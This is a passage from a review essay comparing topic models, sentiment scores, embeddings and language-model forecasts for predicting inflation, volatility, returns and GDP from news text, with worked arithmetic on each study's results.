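Kong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison in *Fusing Narrative Semantics for Financial Volatility Forecasting*, but with embeddings instead of topics. They forecast the next day's volatility of seven large US companies with a neural network that used past volatility, trading volume, an index of implied volatility and the number of news articles. They then added the content of the articles, processed with language models trained only on earlier text. This lowered the error for every company on test data from 2021 to 2023. QLIKE, a score that penalises forecasts more heavily when they are too low, improved by about 7% on average, ranging from 0.3% for Gilead to 11% for Comcast. The original network already used the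 number of articles, so the gain comes from their content. It is also more believable than a gain of 58%. Kong and colleagues picked the seven companies because they had the most news, so companies with little coverage might gain less.

Similarly, Halousková and Lyócsa (2025), in *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy*, improved volatility forecasts for almost all of 404 US stocks by measuring public attention and sentiment towards ten scheduled economic releases. They used social media and search data as well as news, so the improvement doesn't come only from newspapers.

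Oil is a counterexample. In *Big Data Meets the Turbulent Oil Market*, Calomiris, Çakır Melek and Mamaysky (2020) found that measures from news text predicted oil futures returns better than traditional variables, but that traditional variables were more useful for predicting changes in oil volatility. In the version published in January 2026, Calomiris and colleagues attribute their out-of-sample gains to topic models re-estimated as the news came in.

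## Replacing topics with sentiment scores, embeddings or language models

A topic model ignores word order, so it can't tell "unemployment rose as inflation fell" from "inflation rose as unemployment fell", but a language model can. Anyone starting a forecasting project now has to decide whether to estimate topics or instead use a sentiment score from a word list, an embedding, or a forecast that a language model makes itself.

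### What each method keeps and loses

*Forecasting with Economic News* (2022) gives the usual sentiment score as the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the length of the article. The score takes very little computation, and the same text always gets the same score. But it ignores the subject, so a harsh film review can score the same as a report on a bank failure. Tetlock avoided this problem in 2007 by scoring only one column of *The Wall Street Journal*. Tone-adjusted topics are another way to account for the subject. Counting words also gives the wrong sentiment for many phrases, such as "no sign of a recession", which contains a negative word.

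An embedding keeps much more of the text. Word order affects it, so the two sentences about unemployment get different numbers, though probably similar ones because they share a subject. But no single number in the list has a meaning. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, explain that a language model has far more concepts to represent than coordinates, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A forecaster who finds that coordinate 412 predicts inflation can't say why, and won't notice when the reason no longer holds.

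A language model can also answer a specific question about each article. *Parsing the pulse* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses such answers to split the sentiment of US news into demand and supply components. The split matters because strong demand and a supply shortage both raise prices but have opposite effects on output, and a topic about prices would combine them.

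A language model's answers are harder to check and repeat, because they can change from one run to the next or after a small change in the prompt. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much. Chen and colleagues found that the explanations matched poorly with the concepts that contributed to the answers. The model's training data may also cover the period being forecast.

| Method | Result for each text | Subject | Direction of events | Can a person check it? |
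|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic shares | Often 20 to 180 shares | Yes | No | Yes, from the topic's words and articles |
| Dictionary sentiment | One score | No | Roughly | Yes, word by word |
| Embedding | Hundreds or thousands of numbers | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Language model's answer | Whatever the question asks for | Yes | Yes | Only by reading samples |

### Topics against embeddings for Chinese inflation

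The most direct comparison is in *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (Fan, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts China's monthly consumer price inflation from posts on Weibo, a social media site. A search for 25 keywords, such as "rent" and "expensive", returned 119.8 million posts from 2019 to 2023, many of them advertisements. GPT-4 Turbo labelled a sample of 20,000, and the researchers used those labels to train versions of BERT, a much smaller language model from Google. The BERT models then classified the remaining posts, which left 5.79 million about inflation.

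They built two sets of monthly predictors from these posts. One set was the average shares of 20 LDA topics. The other was the averages of each of 768 embedding numbers from a BERT model they had trained to imitate GPT-4's inflation scores. A selection step kept two predictors from each set, and these were added to an autoregression for inflation.

They also tried adding a daily inflation index, the trained BERT model's average score for each day's posts. Their equation uses only the part of the index that its own past values and the text predictors don't explain, measured over three ten-day periods each month. If each of the three measurements has a correlation of 0.3 with the unexplained part of inflation, and they are uncorrelated with one another, the variance of the forecast error falls by 3 × 0.3² = 27%.

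The researchers ran eight tests, with forecast periods of 8 to 15 months that all ended in December 2023. The table shows the average results across the eight tests, divided by those of a plain autoregression, so lower is better.

| Model | Relative RMSE | Relative rate of forecasts with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| Historical average | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LDA topics | 0.87 | 0.74 |
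| BERT embeddings | 1.47 | 2.07 |
| LDA topics and daily index | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| BERT embeddings and daily index | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Topics beat embeddings at all eight lengths, and the embeddings did worse than predicting average inflation. Fan and colleagues suggest that embeddings are noisier. The selection step probably made the problem worse because it used only 34 months of data. If the predictors were noise unrelated to inflation, the best of 20 would typically have a correlation with it of about 0.36 over 34 months, and the best of 768 about 0.54. A search through 768 candidates can therefore find a strong correlation by chance.

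Adding the daily index to the topics helped less than the averages suggest. It made RMSE worse at five of the eight test lengths, and the average improved only because the RMSE ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.59 in the 11-month test. Without that test, the average ratio is 0.87 for topics alone and 0.88 for topics with the index. The index did reduce the number of forecasts with the wrong sign.

All eight tests end in December 2023, so they cover only 15 different months. The forecasts also use posts from the month being forecast, even when the last inflation figure in the data is more than a year old. This gives the text models an unfair advantage over the autoregression, but it doesn't favour topics over embeddings. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that labelled the posts came out in April 2024, and any hindsight in its scores should have helped the embeddings more than the topics. I therefore trust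 the ranking of the two text methods more than the size of either one's gain.

The selection step chose two topics from the full archive, and both make sense as predictors of Chinese inflation. One has words such as "food", "commodity" and "price", and the other has "central bank", "monetary policy" and "loan". When Fan and colleagues refitted LDA to 2022 and 2023 alone, one of the four selected topics was about South Korean housing and technology. Anyone who reads that topic's words can see that it is an unlikely cause of Chinese inflation and drop it, but an embedding coordinate has no word list to check.

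### Labels against embeddings for share returns

Companies generate far more data than a national inflation rate, which should suit embeddings better. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* uses Dow Jones headlines about individual US companies to forecast the next day's share returns from 2004 to 2025. The embeddings come from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and Llama-2, a larger model from Meta. They are compared with a much simpler method based on the categories that the data company RavenPack assigns to headlines, such as an analyst's upgrade or downgrade. Its forecast is the average past return after headlines in the same category.

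The category averages beat both sets of embeddings, as did a cruder version with only 38 broad groups, each split into positive, negative and neutral by a word list. Adding embeddings to the categories helped modestly, and for news about revenue, embeddings ranked returns much better. The noise in daily returns probably explains the overall result. A category average is a single estimate from thousands of headlines, while a regression on embeddings has to estimate a weight for every coordinate.

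The regression also left some of the information in the embeddings unused. For earnings news, the embeddings helped explain how far profits differed from expectations, but the return forecasts reflected little of this. When the researcher rewrote headlines, the forecasts changed much more with whether earnings had risen or fallen than with the size of the change.

This only partly supports using topics, because RavenPack's categories also capture the direction of news. They separate upgrades from downgrades, whereas an LDA topic about analysts' ratings would mix them. The categories' advantage over embeddings is that there are few of them.

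Chen and colleagues found a way to label embeddings. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a language model's internal numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero for any given text. Each entry tends to respond to a single concept. They defined 46 economic topics in advance, such as leverage and monetary policy, and kept the 7,278 of the 131,072 entries that matched one of them. A portfolio that used these entries to predict returns from company news had an annual Sharpe ratio of 5.22, against 3.67 for ordinary embeddings from the same model. A portfolio that used only the 50 most predictive entries had a ratio of 3.84.

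Ratios this high probably exclude trading costs, and the language model's training data may include some of the outcomes. Both problems also affect the ordinary embeddings, so the comparison still suggests that labels need not reduce accuracy.

LDA can also take the target into account. *Does Overnight News Explain Overnight Returns?* fits several topic models, regresses company returns on each model's topic shares, and keeps the model that best explains returns on held-out articles, repeating this for several rounds. The method makes use of differences between LDA runs, which are normally a nuisance. The articles used to choose the model can't also be used to measure its accuracy, so the method needs a third, later set for testing.

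### Does the content add anything to the count?

The number of articles on a subject is easy to compute, so richer methods should have to beat it as a predictor. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) makes this comparison for Australian electricity prices. Adding only the amount of news to a numerical model reduced the average absolute error by about 3.6%. None of the four ways of representing what the articles said improved on that. The best, a set of embeddings, had an error 1.2% higher than the model with the amount of news alone, and word frequencies had an error 21% higher.

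The study also includes a placebo test that replaces the news with articles from 28 days earlier. Embeddings of current news did 4.4% better than the placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Kong and colleagues got the opposite result for company volatility, where the content of articles improved on the number of articles. Company news may be more informative about a company's shares than general news is about electricity prices. The two results are a good reason to include the article count in any test.

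In *Measuring economic outlook in the news*, Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2026) forecast Swiss GDP growth by combining embeddings of 27 million articles with training examples written by a language model. According to SUERF's summary of the same title, they tested the indicator on growth from 1999 to early 2025, and it beat an autoregression, several business and consumer surveys, and two word-list indicators built from the same articles. They did not include a topic model, so the result favours embeddings over word lists but does not show how topics would have performed. The test was also only pseudo out-of-sample, and a recent embedding model may have learned from text about the years it is forecasting.

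### Asking a language model for the forecast

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, asked language models only for figures that had not yet been published, so the models could not have memorized the answers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all with web search, estimated 16 US indicators every hour from the last week of the period being measured until the official release. The main test covers releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

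The researchers scored the models by how well their estimates anticipated the stock market's reaction. From past data, they estimated how far S&P 500 futures move when an indicator differs from the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of professional economists. They used this to turn each model's departure from the consensus into a predicted price move. The score is

(consensus's squared errors − model's squared errors) / (consensus's squared errors + model's squared errors)

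The consensus forecast always implies no market move, because its difference from itself is zero. Suppose that futures fall by 0.4% after one release and rise by 0.2% after another, while a model's estimates imply moves of −0.3% and −0.1%. The squared errors add up to 0.20 for the consensus and 0.10 for the model. The model's score is the difference between these totals divided by their sum, or 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. A score of zero means that the two totals are equal.

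GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie with the professionals, and the other three models scored somewhat lower. The models tended to beat the consensus on production and housing but did worse than it on prices and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for personal consumption accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. Zhao and colleagues found no sign in three tests that the models had copied published forecasts.

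They also simulated a one-dollar bet every hour on prediction markets, using each model's latest estimate. For GDP, three of the four models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast earned more than all of them. For consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus did best. The number of bets makes these results look more reliable than they are. In one window, all 1,423 GDP bets based on GPT-5's estimates depended on a single published figure.

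A second experiment, in July and August 2026, compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single model scored −0.080, the same model with a financial-analysis tool scored −0.055, and a team in which one copy did research and another checked it scored +0.020. To see why the team did better, let r be the actual price move and p the predicted one. The model's gain over the consensus on that release is

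r² − (r − p)² = 2rp − p²

This is positive only if p has the same sign as r and is less than twice its size. Large departures from the consensus therefore reduce accuracy unless they are usually in the right direction. The actual surprises averaged 0.62. The single model's predicted surprises averaged 0.97 and were in the right direction 38% of the time, while the team's averaged 0.26 and were in the right direction 54% of the time.

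If every surprise had been of average size, the single model would have needed to be right 89% of the time to break even, and the team 60%. The team was right 54% of the time, so it was presumably right on the releases that mattered most, which could be luck in a two-month test.

The study has no topic model among its benchmarks, but topics and language models can be compared indirectly. Professional forecasters beat Ellingsen and colleagues' news topics in all 27 of their comparisons, and GPT-5 tied with professionals. This is only weak evidence that language models are better for nowcasting, because the surveys, periods and scores differ. All four language models in the study date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

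A language model can give a fluent explanation for a poor forecast. Chen and colleagues asked one to form expectations about 14 economic variables from news articles, and for 13 of them its answers tracked human surveys about as well as in earlier work. The exception was the three-month Treasury bill rate. During the 2008 crisis, the model predicted that this rate would rise because investors were rushing into safe assets, but a rush into Treasury bills would push their rate down. The model also overlooked the Fed's rate cuts.

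### Why neural networks often make no use of their text

Some forecasters train one neural network on numbers and text together, as the IBM researchers did for Treasury yields. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Text Actually Help?*, examined two such systems and found that the part that processes text gave almost the same output whatever text it received. They call this text collapse.

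One piece of evidence is the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the outputs vary in. It is 2 if they vary equally in two directions and about 1.06 if one of the two has 99% of the weight. Both systems had low values with all six numerical networks the researchers tried. They also tracked the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each part of the network. On environmental data, the text part's gradient in one system fell to a hundredth of the numerical part's within 500 training steps and never recovered.

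This happens because most series resemble their own past. Suppose that past values explain 95% of the variation in a target and the text could explain half of the rest. Past values can reduce the squared error from 1.00 to 0.05, and the text can then reduce it only to 0.025. Training therefore mostly adjusts the part of the model that uses past values, and the text part hardly changes. Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem because it solves for all the weights at once. A topic that explains half of the remaining variation gets its proper weight, though a penalty such as the LASSO's can still remove it.

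The proposed cure gives the text a separate job:

1. A copy of the numerical network forecasts the target from numbers alone. The copy changes slowly, keeping 99% of its old weights at each training step.
2. The program subtracts this forecast from the actual outcome, which leaves the residual.
3. It splits the residual into a smooth trend, rapid noise and whatever remains, which the researchers treat as the effect of events.
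4. The text part learns to predict the trend and the events, but not the noise.

The numerical part can't reduce these errors, so any reduction has to come from the text part. Similarly, Larsen and Thorsrud include past values of the target in their equation to see what a topic adds beyond them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on nine subjects with four numerical networks. It beat the same network without text in 35 of 36 cases, and the two older text systems in 32 of 36. On the economic data, the mean squared error of one network fell from 0.0182 to 0.0083, but with two of the other networks an older text system did slightly better than the method. They also forecast the share prices of six companies, but compared their method only with other text systems. Without a no-change forecast for comparison, those results can't show that the text helped.

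### When text helps

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, found smaller benefits. Models without text had the lowest mean squared error on six of the 14 datasets, systems that combined a text model with a numerical one had the lowest on another six, and language models that forecast directly from a prompt had the lowest on the other two. Adding text did not significantly improve the forecasts of Chronos, a network that Amazon trained on many kinds of series.

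The two studies got opposite results on economic data, although both used the numerical network PatchTST and data from the same public collection. Adding text raised the error from 0.014 to 0.019 in Zhang and colleagues' study but lowered it from 0.0172 to 0.0090 in Nguyen and colleagues'. Differences in how they set up the test or combined the text with the numbers could explain this, so neither result should decide whether text improves these forecasts.

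Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on artificial series. Each series changed direction, and the text gave the new direction, for example "decreasing trend". When the change came where the forecast began, only the text indicated it, and adding text reduced the squared error from 0.811 to 0.477. When the change was already visible in the past data, the error fell only from 0.449 to 0.428. For a change in a seasonal pattern, text reduced the error from 0.299 to 0.008 when the change came where the forecast began, and slightly increased it when the change was already visible.

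This fits the evidence from news topics, which improve forecasts most early in a quarter, before the statistics are published. In both settings, adding text also improved weak numerical models more than strong ones.

In *TSFM Meets LLM*, Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) return to something close to the topic approach, turning the text into numerical predictors before the main model uses it. A small language model makes several forecasts from the past data and the text. The median and spread of these forecasts become two extra input series for Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos, so that it can learn to rely on the language model's forecasts only when they agree with each other.

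Across 30 datasets, the text-based method had an average absolute error of 0.719, against 0.745 for Chronos-2 alone. But the text-based method had also received extra training. Chronos-2 with extra training and no text had an error of 0.738, so the text-based method's gain over it was about 2.6%. The "up to 12%" in the paper's abstract is the most favourable case. Forecasts got worse when the text was misleading, especially if the language model's forecasts agreed with one another. The spread between those forecasts measures only how consistent they are, so a small spread doesn't mean they are accurate.

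### Choosing a method

The length of the target's history matters most. With only 60 months of inflation data, a forecaster can't estimate weights for hundreds of embedding coordinates. With millions of headlines about individual companies, embeddings become practical, though they are only worth using if they forecast better than simple category averages.

Topics are also easier to test fairly on historical data than language models are. A topic model fitted only to text from before 2005 can't reflect what happened in 2008, so a researcher can test it over several recessions. A language model may have memorized figures published before its training ended, so only its forecasts of later figures are a fair test. Researchers who must show that a method worked in past crises therefore have a strong reason to use topics or a fixed word list.

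There is evidence that topics add useful information to good benchmarks. *Nowcasting German GDP with Text Data* (Okuneva, Hauber and colleagues, 2024) found that news topics contained information that professional forecasts did not. Combining forecasts based on topics with forecasts based on economic statistics was more accurate than using the statistics alone at every horizon, and the improvement was largest for nowcasts.

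Topics are easy to reproduce with a fixed random seed, though another seed can give different topics. An open embedding model is also reproducible as long as the researcher keeps a copy of it, which isn't possible with a commercial language model that its owner can withdraw or change.

Low cost is a weaker argument for using topics than it used to be. If an article averages 500 tokens and a small language model costs 10 cents per million tokens (both figures are invented), processing Ellingsen and colleagues' 22.5 million articles once would cost about $1,100. The Weibo researchers paid for only 20,000 labels and used a smaller model to label the rest, and the Swiss indicator runs on mid-level hardware. LDA has no such fees, but a researcher has to spend time cleaning the vocabulary and labelling the topics.

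Topics are a poor choice when the forecast depends on the direction of a text's argument. Every FOMC statement mentions inflation and employment, but a forecaster needs to know whether it suggests higher or lower rates. There are only a few hundred statements, so a language model can score them all and a person can check the scores by hand. For a large newspaper archive, a forecaster could ask a language model to assign each article to a fixed list of subjects and mark whether conditions are improving or worsening. This would keep the readable labels of a topic model and add direction, and the stock-return evidence suggests that the combination is hard to outperform.
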